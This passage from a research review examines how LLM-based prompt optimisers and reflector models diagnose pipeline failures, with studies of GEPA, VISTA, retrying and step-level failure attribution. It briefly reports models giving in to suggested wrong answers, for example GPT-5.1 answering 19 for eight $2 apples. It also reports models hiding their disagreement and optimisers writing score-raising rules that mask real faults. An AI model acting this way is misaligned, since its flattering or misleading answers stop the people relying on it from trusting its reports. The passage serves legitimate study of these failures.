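These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the tests had limited statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Melcer and colleagues calculated power for a large effect, a gap between the two averages equal to 0.8 times the typical spread between runs. Each comparison with 30 runs had a 79% chance of detecting a gap that big, and each comparison with five runs had a 12% chance. The runs with selection therefore provide almost no evidence about whether wrong answers hurt, and even the larger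 comparisons could easily have missed a moderate drop. To show that wrong answers are harmless, researchers would have to choose the largest drop they are willing to ignore and then rule out anything bigger.

Still, a method that worked like gradient descent should have collapsed when given random answers, and a collapse is the effect these tests were most likely to detect.

Melcer and colleagues also compared the staged method, using the correct key, with a "blind" method that asked Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any examples. The staged method did better on Web of Lies and on the arithmetic problems. So the reflector seems to benefit from reading real attempts, even though it doesn't seem to need correct information about which of them were wrong.

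### The right rule for the wrong reason

One of the best Web of Lies prompts had eight sections. Melcer and colleagues tested each section by removing it and by using it alone, and found that the third mattered. That section was an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The claim about the puzzles is false, since "unknown" is sometimes the correct answer.

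They traced the claim back to comments by a second model, the critic, which graded Claude's answers in that run without seeing the answer key. The key was used only to improve the critic's own prompt. In one round Claude answered "unknown" to every question. On a puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima, the critic scored that answer 0 and wrote that careful analysis shows all three to be truthful, but the clues don't determine whether one of them is. The next model in the chain read the critic's comments and concluded that such puzzles are designed to have definite answers. Another model turned this into advice about the prompt, and a later revision put it in capitals.

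The rule raised accuracy because Claude answered "unknown" far too often, usually when it had given up on a puzzle it could have solved. The critic correctly noticed this behavior but gave a false reason for it. An edit that discourages a behavior strongly enough can work even if the explanation for that behavior is wrong.

A more accurate rule worked less well. When the reflector had the correct answers, it had to allow for puzzles that really are undetermined, so it typically wrote milder advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude often followed this advice only partly and gave up anyway.

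Melcer and colleagues call the harsher rule "prevalence hacking", because it works only while "unknown" is rarely the right answer. In a made-up example of how it could go wrong, the model without the rule solves 40% of the puzzles that have definite answers and correctly recognises 80% of those that don't. With the rule, it solves 70% of the first group and recognises none of the second.

| Share of puzzles with no definite answer | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
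|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 63% |
| 27% | 51% | 51% |
| 50% | 60% | 35% |

At 10% the rule looks excellent on any test set with the same mix of puzzles, even a held-out one. At 50% it does serious damage. Someone who knew why the rule worked would expect this and track how common "unknown" answers were becoming, but anyone who believed the stated reason would have no cause to check.

The invoice pipeline could easily end up with a rule like this. Suppose the model sometimes replies "not found" when it has overlooked a date, and the developer adds "Every invoice states its issue date. Never answer 'not found'." If the converter seldom loses a header, accuracy goes up. But when it does lose one, the model will now return the due date, and the developer will no longer see the "not found" that would have exposed the fault.

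### Advice that helps whatever went wrong

Advice to reason step by step, check the result and use the required format helps on many tasks, so a reflector can produce a useful edit without understanding any of the failures. Running an optimiser that doesn't show the reflector any failures can reveal how much this general advice helps.

Zhou and Cheng (2026) did this in *What Should the Reflector See?* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that both performed the tasks and rewrote the prompts. Their search, modelled on the widely used optimiser GEPA, ran for 20 rounds. In most versions, the program fully scored a new prompt only if it beat the old one on three examples. The table gives the gain over the seed prompt on held-out tests, in percentage points. The last column averages the other four datasets, which cover olympiad maths, science questions, questions about short passages and instruction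 following.

| What the reflector saw | All five datasets | LiveBench-Math | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 33.7 | 1.5 |
| Failures and successes in balanced numbers | 7.5 | 28.2 | 2.3 |
| A random mix | 3.6 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| No examples | 4.5 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| No examples, and no three-example check | 1.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

A reflector that saw no examples did about as well as one that saw a random mix, as long as the program tested the rewrites. Failures were far more useful on LiveBench-Math, a set of competition and advanced maths problems, but on the other four datasets, showing only failures did no better on average than showing nothing.

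The maths result is an exception, and it may mean that reading failures teaches something specific about solving such problems. But answers that ran past the length limit counted as failures, so some of the gain could have come from advice to be brief, which would help on any task with such a limit.

Small differences in this table mean little, because Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per dataset, and an unchanged prompt's score moved by as much as 1.3 points when they retested it.

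### More candidates, more chances

An optimiser that writes many prompts and keeps the best doesn't need good explanations, only varied ones. If each rewrite has a chance *q* of being an improvement, and the rewrites are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* is an improvement is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a 20% chance of helping (*q* = 20%), five independent rewrites have a 67% chance of including at least one improvement. Rewrites by the same model tend to resemble each other, so the benefit of trying several is smaller in practice. The program must also be able to recognise the improvement.

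A validation set could help by rejecting edits that make the prompt worse or by giving the program several chances to find a good one. To test this, Melcer and colleagues returned to Web of Lies with the critic and compared 40 runs without selection with runs that chose among one to five candidates, using 15 runs for each number. Choosing among five was significantly better than no selection (p = 0.0014), but testing a single candidate and keeping it only if it helped was not (p = 0.44). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of candidates, though only fairly weakly. In this setting, selection seems to have helped mainly by finding good prompts.

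This counts against asking for one explanation, making one edit and keeping it if the evaluation improves, because that procedure is most like the single-candidate version. Asking for five different edits and scoring them all would make better use of the model's ideas, and the developer wouldn't have to decide which explanation was true.

Selection depends on correct scoring. When Melcer and colleagues put wrong answers in the validation set as well as the training set, the staged method got significantly worse on the arithmetic problems. They found no such drop in their other comparisons, which had only five runs each. Scoring errors plausibly do more harm than errors in the diagnosis, because the scores determine which prompt is kept.

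### A second attempt

A useless edit can also seem to work because the model happens to get the answer right on the next run. If it gets an invoice right on eight runs in ten, a rerun after a failure will probably succeed even without the edit.

Measuring how much an explanation adds requires a comparison group that tries again without one. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) included such a group. Nine models took a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 made 214 mistakes on its first attempt. For each wrong answer, the model reflected on its mistake and then answered again with one part of its reflection in the prompt, such as an explanation of the error or a list of instructions. In the "retry" condition, the only feedback was that the first answer was wrong.

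| What GPT-4 received before its second attempt | Final accuracy | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the news that it was wrong | 82.7% | 19% |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% | 21% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 25% |
| Instructions for solving the problem | 84.9% | 29% |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6% | 42% |
| A worked solution | 92.5% | 65% |

Since most of these questions have four or five options, guessing at random would have corrected 20–25% of the mistakes. Plain retrying did no better than that, but it still looks like a four-point improvement over the first attempt. Across the nine models, retrying gained 7.6 points on average and explanations gained 14.2, so retrying alone could account for just over half of the apparent benefit of explaining. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, explaining and retrying gave practically the same result.

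The rest of the benefit is also questionable because the models had the correct answer when they wrote their reflections. Renze and Guven then removed the answer itself from the reflections, but they acknowledge that the explanations, instructions and solutions still hinted at it. The models also retried only the questions they had gotten wrong, so the experiment couldn't detect regressions.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, ran a similar comparison without an answer key on eight newer models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to write trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer, without copying published ones. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the reader has to find the price of the ball. (It is 5 cents, not 10.) After a failure, a model either critiqued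 its own question and tried again, or simply tried again.

The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But when a second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first in 85% of cases. Because a few faults were very common, Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced about 75%. Plain retrying did not differ significantly from using keywords or instructions. Explanations did slightly better overall, but the difference was not significant in six of the eight models. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from trying again. The exact percentages are uncertain because other language models did the grading, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.

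When a program can check answers automatically, retrying is often also cheaper. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) let GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B retry puzzles, programming problems and factual questions until they were right or the budget ran out. Within the same budget, simple step-by-step prompting with retries beat Reflexion, a method in which the model comments on its failures before trying again. They expect Reflexion to overtake it on the programming problems with a larger budget.

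Even true explanations may add little in such settings. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments with older models on planning, graph colouring and an arithmetic puzzle, where a program that couldn't be wrong checked each answer. The feedback on a wrong answer was either just that it was wrong, or also the first error, or, in two of the tasks, all the errors. In two of the three tasks, more detailed feedback made performance worse. Asking the same question repeatedly, with no feedback, gave comparable gains.

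However, a retry corrects one answer, while a prompt edit has to help with new inputs. These experiments show that luck can make an edit look successful on the case it was written to fix, but not that edits in general work only by luck. An edit that still helps on a large held-out test set is unlikely to be a fluke.

### When the evidence does matter

Several recent studies suggest that what the reflector reads can make a large difference. *STEVE* (2026) found that one round of feedback on cases the model had got wrong improved the prompt, while feedback on cases it had got right sharply lowered accuracy. This fits Ma and colleagues' result if the reflector mainly needs something that looks like a failure. A reflector asked to criticise a correct answer has to invent a problem, whereas a fabricated error at least gives it a plausible one, and the resulting advice may still be useful.

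*MoMHa* (2026) tested how the amount of feedback an optimiser receives affects the agent scaffolds it rewrites. On an artificial text-classification task, the best scaffold reached 41.0% accuracy when the optimiser received only scores, 34.9% when it also received written summaries, and 57.0% when it received the full traces. The suggested reason is that a summary hides which of several model calls went wrong, whereas a full trace lets the optimiser find that call and change only that one.

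*MemSteer* (2026) reports a better result for written diagnoses. Its optimiser redesigns the memory that an agent uses to store and look up a user's history. Giving the optimiser the records that the agent should have found helped only a little. It got the best overall score when each failure was also diagnosed and the failures were sampled evenly across types. But those diagnoses were based on unusually good evidence, because the diagnosing program had the correct answer and the records the agent had needed, and could compare them with what the agent had retrieved.

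## When does the explanation point engineers at the wrong cause?

A wrong explanation does little harm if the resulting edit works anyway, but it does more if the edits fail and engineers keep working on a part that was never broken. The clearest published example involves GEPA, the optimiser Zhou and Cheng modelled their search on.

### How GEPA edits a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed the optimiser for pipelines with one or more prompts. It starts with a pool that contains only the seed prompt and repeats five steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

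1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training examples.
2. Collect each run's trace, its score and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show all this to the reflector with the current prompt, and ask for a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless the score improves.
5. Score a surviving prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

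At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 1, GEPA chooses among several prompts, because a search that always picks the best one tends to get stuck refining one idea. It considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on some. Suppose prompt A handles invoices 1, 2 and 3, prompt B handles 1 and 4, and prompt C handles 1 and 2. GEPA ignores C because A handles the same two invoices plus invoice 3. It keeps B, despite B's lower average, because only B handles invoice 4. A is among the best on three invoices and B on two, so GEPA picks A 60% of the time and B 40%.

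Under GEPA's standing instructions, the reflector must work out the task from the examples, then write down any specialist facts and any general strategy that the responses reveal. The instructions don't include looking for a fault in the existing prompt. This encourages the reflector to add advice even when the prompt needs a correction instead.

### An answer before its working

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, ran GEPA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, starting from what they describe as GEPA's official seed prompt for that task. The prompt asked for a "final_answer" field followed by a "solution_pad" field for the working, so the model had to give its answer before it wrote any working. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so it had nowhere else to work the problem out.

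With this prompt, the model solved 23.81% of the 1,319 test problems. When the researchers swapped the two fields and changed nothing else, it solved 85.59%, so the field order caused most of the failures.

In the published record of ten GEPA rounds, six edits passed the small-batch test, and all six kept the answer before the working. They added instructions to interpret phrases such as "round trip" precisely, check the arithmetic, show every step and validate the final answer, but the model had already written its answer before it could check anything. The eighth edit even added an example of correct output with the answer first. GEPA's final prompt scored 13.50%.

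Liu and colleagues conclude that the reflector attributed failures to the model's reasoning round after round. They infer this from the edits, because GEPA doesn't record a diagnosis. The inference seems fair, since nearly every addition was about how to reason or calculate.

The fall from 23.81% to 13.50% is less certain. The researchers ran each setting once, and when they replaced the reflector (Qwen3-8B) with GPT-4o-mini, the final prompt scored 23.43%, about the same as the seed. The best prompt in the published record also got 38% of the 50 validation problems right, up from 26% for the seed. A prompt with a true accuracy of 13.5% would almost never score 38% on 50 problems by luck, so something else probably differed between validation and test. It is safer to conclude that GEPA left a serious fault in place while its validation scores rose.

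### Blind spot or weak reflector?

The field-order fault was visible in the reflector's input, which included both the prompt and outputs that gave the answer first. Liu and colleagues argue that a reflector can only propose causes it readily generates, and that field order isn't one of them. They say a lack of capability doesn't fully explain the problem, because both reflectors missed the fault.

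But both reflectors were weak. Qwen3-8B is a small model and GPT-4o-mini was a budget model from 2024, so we can't infer much from their failure about what a strong model would have noticed. The prompts may also have contributed to the failure. GEPA's instructions invite additions, and the seed prompt warned that any deviation from its output format would cause an error, so a reflector could reasonably have taken that format as a fixed requirement of the surrounding program. Testing these possibilities would require a much stronger reflector and revised instructions that ask what is wrong with the current prompt.

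The same fault can make little difference on another task. On AIME, a much harder maths competition, GPT-4.1-mini scored 38.67% with the faulty field order and 40.00% with the corrected one, a difference of two answers in 150. An engineer who learned about field order from one project could therefore wrongly blame it for a failure in the next.

### What the checklist proves

Liu and colleagues built their own optimiser, VISTA, which separates the diagnosis from the edit. In a typical round, one model call proposes three possible causes and another writes a separate edit for each. The program tests all three edits on the same eight examples and keeps the best if it improves the score. Occasionally it starts again from a blank prompt instead. VISTA reached 87.57% from the same faulty seed.

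In its first round, VISTA tested edits for field order, unclear instructions and a poor reasoning strategy. The field-order edit raised the score from two correct out of eight to all eight, and the other two edits made no difference.

However, the model had help identifying field order as a possible cause. VISTA gives it a hand-compiled checklist of seven fault types, and the first is this exact fault, an output format that requires the answer before the reasoning.

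| Version of VISTA | Accuracy from the faulty seed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.57% |
| Checklist only, no free hypotheses or restarts | 85.60% |
| Free hypotheses only, no checklist or restarts | 22.97% |

The rescue therefore shows that Qwen3-8B could recognise and repair the fault once someone had named it, and that a small test could confirm the repair. This gives some support to the idea of a blind spot, since the model hadn't identified the fault by itself. The rescue doesn't show that VISTA can find faults that nobody anticipated. To test that, the researchers would need to remove the first entry from the checklist and run VISTA again.

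An entry may help with faults close to the one it describes. Another seed prompt had an answer field but no field for working. VISTA applied the field-order label to that prompt too, and validation accuracy rose from 26% to 76% in one step.

A checklist is still a good idea for a development team, because it reminds engineers to consider faults that someone has diagnosed before. But VISTA's list would not help with the invoice whose header the converter dropped. Six of the list's seven entries describe faults in the prompt, the seventh is a catch-all, and the question in its template is what "in the current prompt causes the failure".

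### Rules against empty answers

A stronger reflector can also produce doubtful advice. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as the reflector for GEPA and for SkillOpt, an optimiser that makes small edits to a page of advice placed before the task. They optimised prompts for two open models run locally, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks included HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Both optimisers started from one-line prompts, and the researchers also tested longer prompts they had written themselves.

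| Test | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

The HotpotQA scores are F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and the MATH-500 scores are percentages of exact matches. The tests consisted of 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 maths problems that the optimisers had not used. Four of the eight comparisons between an optimiser and the one-line prompt remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests: GEPA's two gains on MATH-500 and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA. For Qwen on HotpotQA, GEPA found nothing better than the one-line prompt and returned it unchanged.

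These results come from single optimisation runs. In an earlier Qwen run, where many more calls failed, SkillOpt scored slightly higher than GEPA on MATH-500 (86.4 against 85.2). In a pilot that started from a carefully written HotpotQA prompt, neither optimiser found an improvement.

GEPA's HotpotQA prompt for DeepSeek contains the heading "CRITICAL -- NEVER RETURN AN EMPTY RESPONSE". Below it are instructions to guess even when unsure, answer quickly and not overthink. These instructions imply that the model returns an empty response when it is uncertain or bogged down in a long paragraph.

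A limit on output length is another possible cause. The researchers capped HotpotQA responses at 512 tokens, and DeepSeek's hidden reasoning appears to count towards such caps, so a model could run out of tokens before it wrote a visible answer. That definitely happened on MATH-500. With its one-line prompt, DeepSeek gave empty answers to 12 problems that it later answered correctly with GEPA's prompt, and in all 12 cases it had used up its limit of 4,096 tokens.

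Giummarra and colleagues don't report what caused the empty responses on HotpotQA. The token cap seems a more likely cause than the time limit, because all 500 test calls with the one-line prompt finished successfully. But the reflector was reading training runs, where some calls may not have finished. Nobody tried raising the cap, and GEPA couldn't have, since it can only change the prompt.

The rules did not visibly help. Answers failed a check if they were empty or longer than 120 characters. Of 500 answers, 14 failed with the one-line prompt and 30 failed with GEPA's prompt. The average response time rose from 15.2 to 21.7 seconds, despite the instruction to be quick. Some of the extra failures may be overlong answers, because GEPA's prompt also asked for full names and qualifiers.

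On MATH-500, working around the limit did help. GEPA's prompt told DeepSeek to output only the final answer, which cut the average response from 1,104 to 727 tokens. Of the 18 problems that changed from wrong to right, 12 were the empty answers. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a form the grader didn't accept. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty maths. A developer who saw accuracy rise by 5.6 points might easily conclude that the model had become better at maths, when a higher token limit and a more lenient grader might have achieved much the same.

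According to the Qwen prompt for MATH-500, several earlier attempts scored zero because the reasoning ran too long and timed out. That may have been true in training, but in the final test the one-line prompt lost only one of 250 problems to a timeout, while GEPA's prompt solved 22 problems that the one-line prompt had not. Avoiding timeouts can explain at most one of those 22. On some of the others, the one-line prompt's responses may have reached the token limit instead, in which case the explanation was right about length but wrong about which limit mattered.

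### When to expect a phantom cause

These cases suggest several conditions under which a model is likely to name a false cause, and any of them could occur in the invoice pipeline.

| Condition | What happened to the invoice | A likely phantom cause |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is in the text, but the model doesn't consider it | The prompt asks for the date first and the evidence for it second | Careless reading |
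| The cause is not in the text | The converter dropped the header | Ambiguous wording |
| The failure was chance | The same prompt usually returns 3 April | Something unusual about this invoice |
| The fault lies outside the prompt | The clerk entered the wrong date in the evaluation, so the grader rejected a correct answer | Confusion between two kinds of date |
| The question suggests a cause | The developer asked, "Did the word 'date' confuse you?" | The word "date" |

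The conditions can overlap. For example, a token limit lies outside the prompt and usually doesn't appear in the text. But a visible fault outside the prompt, such as a lookup that timed out, can still lead to a pointless edit if the optimiser is allowed to change only the prompt.

Chance can also make a bad edit look good on a whole set of examples, as may have happened with SkillOpt's advice for DeepSeek on HotpotQA. The advice told the model to copy phrases attached to the answer, for example "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits because it raised the score on 100 selection examples by 0.8 points. On the test set, the finished advice lowered the score by 6.2 points, which the researchers attribute to longer answers.

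Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large a gain chance alone could produce when an optimiser tries *k* useless edits on *n* examples and keeps the best:

expected apparent gain ≈ (σ ÷ √n) × √(2 ln k)

Here σ measures how much the difference between the old and new scores varies across examples. With σ at 32.3 points, *n* at 100 and *k* at 20, the formula gives 7.9 points. It treats the edits as independent, so it probably overstates the effect, but a gain of 0.8 points was clearly no evidence that the rule helped. Even a large gain can fail to carry over to the test set. SkillOpt's advice for Qwen on HotpotQA raised the selection score by 15.6 points but lowered the test score by 3.2.

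### Failures that no prompt edit can prevent

In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team that includes GEPA's lead author, tested how such failures affect GEPA. Their example is an agent that fails to buy something from a shopping website. If it overlooked a required option, a new instruction to check for required fields may help. If the purchase button was temporarily broken, the reflector may add an instruction to look for other ways to buy things, which the agent will keep following after the button works again.

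Researchers sorted tasks on a copy of the software-development site GitLab into four groups: easy ones that always succeeded, fixable ones that a better prompt could solve, impossible ones that always failed, and flaky ones that succeeded only sometimes. Flaky tasks had ambiguous requests or were graded inconsistently by the grading model. GEPA solved nearly all 16 fixable tasks when it trained on them together with easy ones, but never more than 12 when the fixable tasks were mixed with impossible or flaky ones.

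Yu and colleagues suggest that the bad tasks contaminated the prompt. Those tasks may also have taken up budget that GEPA could have used on the fixable ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also measured success on the training tasks themselves.

Even a few bad tasks can affect many edits. If 5% of tasks are impossible or flaky and each batch contains 16 tasks, the chance that a batch includes at least one bad task is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Testing each edit before accepting it doesn't fully solve this, because test scores are also noisy and rejecting a bad edit doesn't make the reflector write a better one.

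The researchers therefore added a "curator", a model that reads the history of each task and skips tasks that seem unlikely to be informative. It also gives the reflector an earlier successful run to compare with a failure. On four simulated websites, with Claude Opus 5 as the reflector, success on new tasks was 73.1% with the seed prompt, 79.5% with GEPA and 84.5% with the curator. The pattern was the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reflector, so the curator helped strong reflectors too.

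Comparing failures with successes seems to matter as much as the filtering. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, GEPA scored 38.0%. Filtering alone raised this to 46.9%, adding successful runs alone raised it to 46.8%, and both together raised it to 58.7%. A developer can do the same by showing the model a similar invoice that the pipeline read correctly, which at least rules out explanations that apply equally to both. If the model attributes the failure to the prompt's wording, it also has to explain why the same wording worked on the other invoice.

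Repeated failure alone is a poor guide to which tasks to skip. Yu and colleagues tried a rule that skipped a task for three rounds after three failures in a row. The rule did about as well as the curator's filtering on AppWorld, where grading was reliable, but worse on GitLab, where an inconsistent grader could make a flaky task look hard.

*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in commercial use that investigates the cause of a failure before anyone trains the model on it. Where possible, the system replays the failed case while varying the model, the prompt and the tools separately. If it can't isolate the cause, it may record several causes or label the cause unknown. The investigation is meant to keep the agent from learning to work around a broken tool or a badly calibrated grader. GEPA and VISTA have no equivalent of the "unknown" label, and developers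 also rule out that answer when they expect the model to give a reason every time they ask why it failed.

Sometimes the fault is in the model's own abilities. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tracked which diagnosed problems were followed by better scores after the next edit. Scores often improved after that edit when the problem was a concrete error in selecting an answer, such as quoting the wrong span of text. Persistent maths errors often took several revisions, and some of the more complex ones may need a remedy other than a new prompt. These associations don't show that the diagnoses caused the improvements.

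A partly correct diagnosis may be worse than none. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents that correctly detected, located and diagnosed a failure were significantly better at avoiding it later. Finding the right step without the right diagnosis was associated with worse avoidance. This too is only a correlation, but an agent could plausibly become more cautious at the right step in the wrong way.

### Questions that suggest the answer

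Developers usually have a theory by the time they ask the model why it failed, and they often put it in the question. "Was the prompt ambiguous?" invites agreement, particularly since most prompts are ambiguous in some way. OpenAI's diagnostic template and ProTeGi similarly assume the prompt is at fault when they ask which part of it is responsible.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what users say, suggests that asking one model to check another's diagnosis is risky. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems along with a wrong answer that people typically reach by intuition. Accuracy fell for every model and setting tested. When the wrong answer came with a plausible justification written by a model, some of the best performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were highly vulnerable to it. A developer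 who pastes in another model's diagnosis and asks whether it is right creates much the same situation.

Models can also work backwards from the suggestion. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.1 had to calculate the cost of eight apples at $2 each, with a hint that the answer was 19. It correctly worked out that the first five apples cost $10, later noted that the user had calculated 19, and answered 19. This is a single example from a test designed to mislead, but it shows that written working can lead to a suggested conclusion even when the arithmetic is trivial. In the same paper, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints in 24–32% of easier problems but in none of a harder set. The suggested reason is that the model lacked the skill to construct a plausible path to the hint. If so, a more capable model might be better at justifying a developer's mistaken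 theory.

Developers can also miss a model's disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that models often obscured their objections with indirect or affirmative phrasing. A reply that begins "You're right that the wording could be clearer" may go on to say that the wording probably wasn't the problem, but a developer may stop reading before then.

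All three studies concern false answers or facts, and none tests whether a model will accept a suggested cause for its own mistake. Models are probably no more resistant to that kind of suggestion, since a model can recalculate the price of eight apples but often can't check why it returned a particular date. Karvonen and colleagues' Reddit experiment is consistent with this. Opus blamed the user's stated verdict every time, whether or not the verdict had affected the answer.

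Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, recommend treating a user's explanation as one possible cause to investigate, not as evidence for that cause. In their example, a water pump sometimes fails to start but runs normally once started. The owner might suspect the pressure switch when the real fault is a worn capacitor in the motor's starting circuit. Their system lists rival causes and asks questions whose answers would favour one over another, such as whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. It changes its assessment only when an answer provides new information, so the owner's guess alone would not change it.

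For the invoice, a neutral question would be "What could have led to 3 May, and what would you expect to see in each case?" Developers who have already suggested a cause can open a fresh session and suggest a different one, such as the converter losing the header. If the model agrees just as readily, its first agreement was very weak evidence.

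## Can a model find the step that broke a pipeline or an agent run?

The invoice pipeline has only a few places where a date can go wrong, so a developer could check them all. But an agent that plans a trip may take 150 steps, and if the plan goes over budget, the developer needs to know which steps to check. Models can often name the part of the system responsible. They are worse at naming the exact step, and they do worst on the longest runs researchers have tested.

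### Why long runs are harder

An early mistake may not show until much later. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed agent runs from tasks such as coding, travel planning and web browsing. People marked the step where each failure began, and in the median run 48 more steps followed it. In one case, an agent recorded nightly room prices as totals for two nights. Later steps built an itinerary on those figures and checked the budget repeatedly. One check corrected an unrelated mistake in the food and activity costs but didn't correct the lodging total. A developer reading back from the end would first find several steps that repeat the error and several checks that missed it.

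A run can also contain more than one error. *VERSE* (2026) reports that injecting two faults at once into runs that had succeeded made 81% of them fail, more than either fault did alone. An engineer can therefore fix one fault correctly, see the run fail again because of the other, and discard a correct diagnosis.

The third difficulty is that an error often shows up in a component that is working correctly. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a pipeline that retrieves documents, turns them into hints and answers from the hints. The pipeline was asked which medium-duty truck engine Chevrolet had also used in its intermediate and pony cars. It answered "small-block V8", but the right answer is the Chevrolet Big Block. The answering step had followed its hints faithfully, and the fault was in an earlier search that didn't include the words "Big Block".

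TextGrad, an optimiser that passes written criticism backwards through a pipeline, started at the answering step, with an instruction to review which engine family suits heavier vehicles. Two steps back, the criticism had become the vaguer "Improve retrieval of Chevrolet engine types", and the retriever never received the missing keyword. The answering step could only have followed its instruction by guessing. A developer makes the same mistake by adding a rule about dates when the converter has dropped the invoice's header.

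### What counts as the step that caused the failure?

Most recent work uses a definition from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. As Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, restate it, the *decisive error* is the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed. Let τ be a failed run with steps 1 to *T*, and let τₜ be the run that would have followed if step *t* had been correct. *F* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Counting only steps that contain an error, the decisive one is

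t* = min { t : F(τ) = 1 and F(τₜ) = 0 }

The responsible agent is whichever agent acted at step t*.

The condition that the step be erroneous matters because, without it, the final step would qualify in almost every failure. Here, replacing the pipeline's last output with "Big Block" would also have turned failure into success, but the definition excludes the answering step because it handled its hints correctly.

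Some failures don't fit the definition well. If a run contains two independent errors and either would sink it, correcting one still leaves a failure, so no step qualifies. Chance is a bigger problem in practice. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, took 54 successful agent runs and repeated each three times with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. With systems this unstable, a single corrected run proves little, and it makes more sense to compare probabilities:

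effect of step t = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t unchanged)

The formula also assumes that *F* is right. If the grader rejected a correct answer, searching for the step that caused the failure is pointless, which is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before attributing a failure to an agent.

People often disagree about the answer too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators studied the same run, they named the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for benchmarks that accept several responsible steps. A model that names the exact step 50% of the time may therefore be useful more often than that, since some of its "wrong" answers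 are steps a careful person would also have picked.

### How well models do from the log alone

Who&When consists of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and the decisive step marked by hand. Its creators tried three ways of asking a model to find them. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found the error, or did a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that it judged to contain the error. The best accuracy in 2025 was about 53% for the agent and 14% for the step.

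Deng and colleagues repeated all three with 2026 models. The best results, 64.1% for the agent and 37.5% for the step, came from binary search with Qwen3.8-Max. Their own method, DeFA, did better. The table gives accuracy with GLM-5.2, the model DeFA worked best with.

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
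| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

A model that reads the whole log gets within three steps of the error about as often as DeFA does. The model's low score for the exact step may be partly due to how it counts steps, since many of its answers are off by exactly one. Zhang and colleagues got at least 30% with the same method on the same benchmark, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so small differences in set-up matter and scores from different papers are hard to compare.

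DeFA first has the model work out which steps used content from which earlier steps. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each one's error came from and what later steps did with it, and chooses among them. In one Who&When run, the task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent retrieved the correct ranking at step 12, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the system reported five films instead of six at step 19. DeFA identified step 16 as the error, as the human annotators had. The retrieval was correct and a later step misused it, which is the reverse of the Chevrolet case. Telling the two kinds of failure apart requires comparing what a step received with what it did.

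Scores vary enormously between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Average steps | Best agent or role score | Best exact-step score | Method and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% | DeFA, GLM-5.2 |
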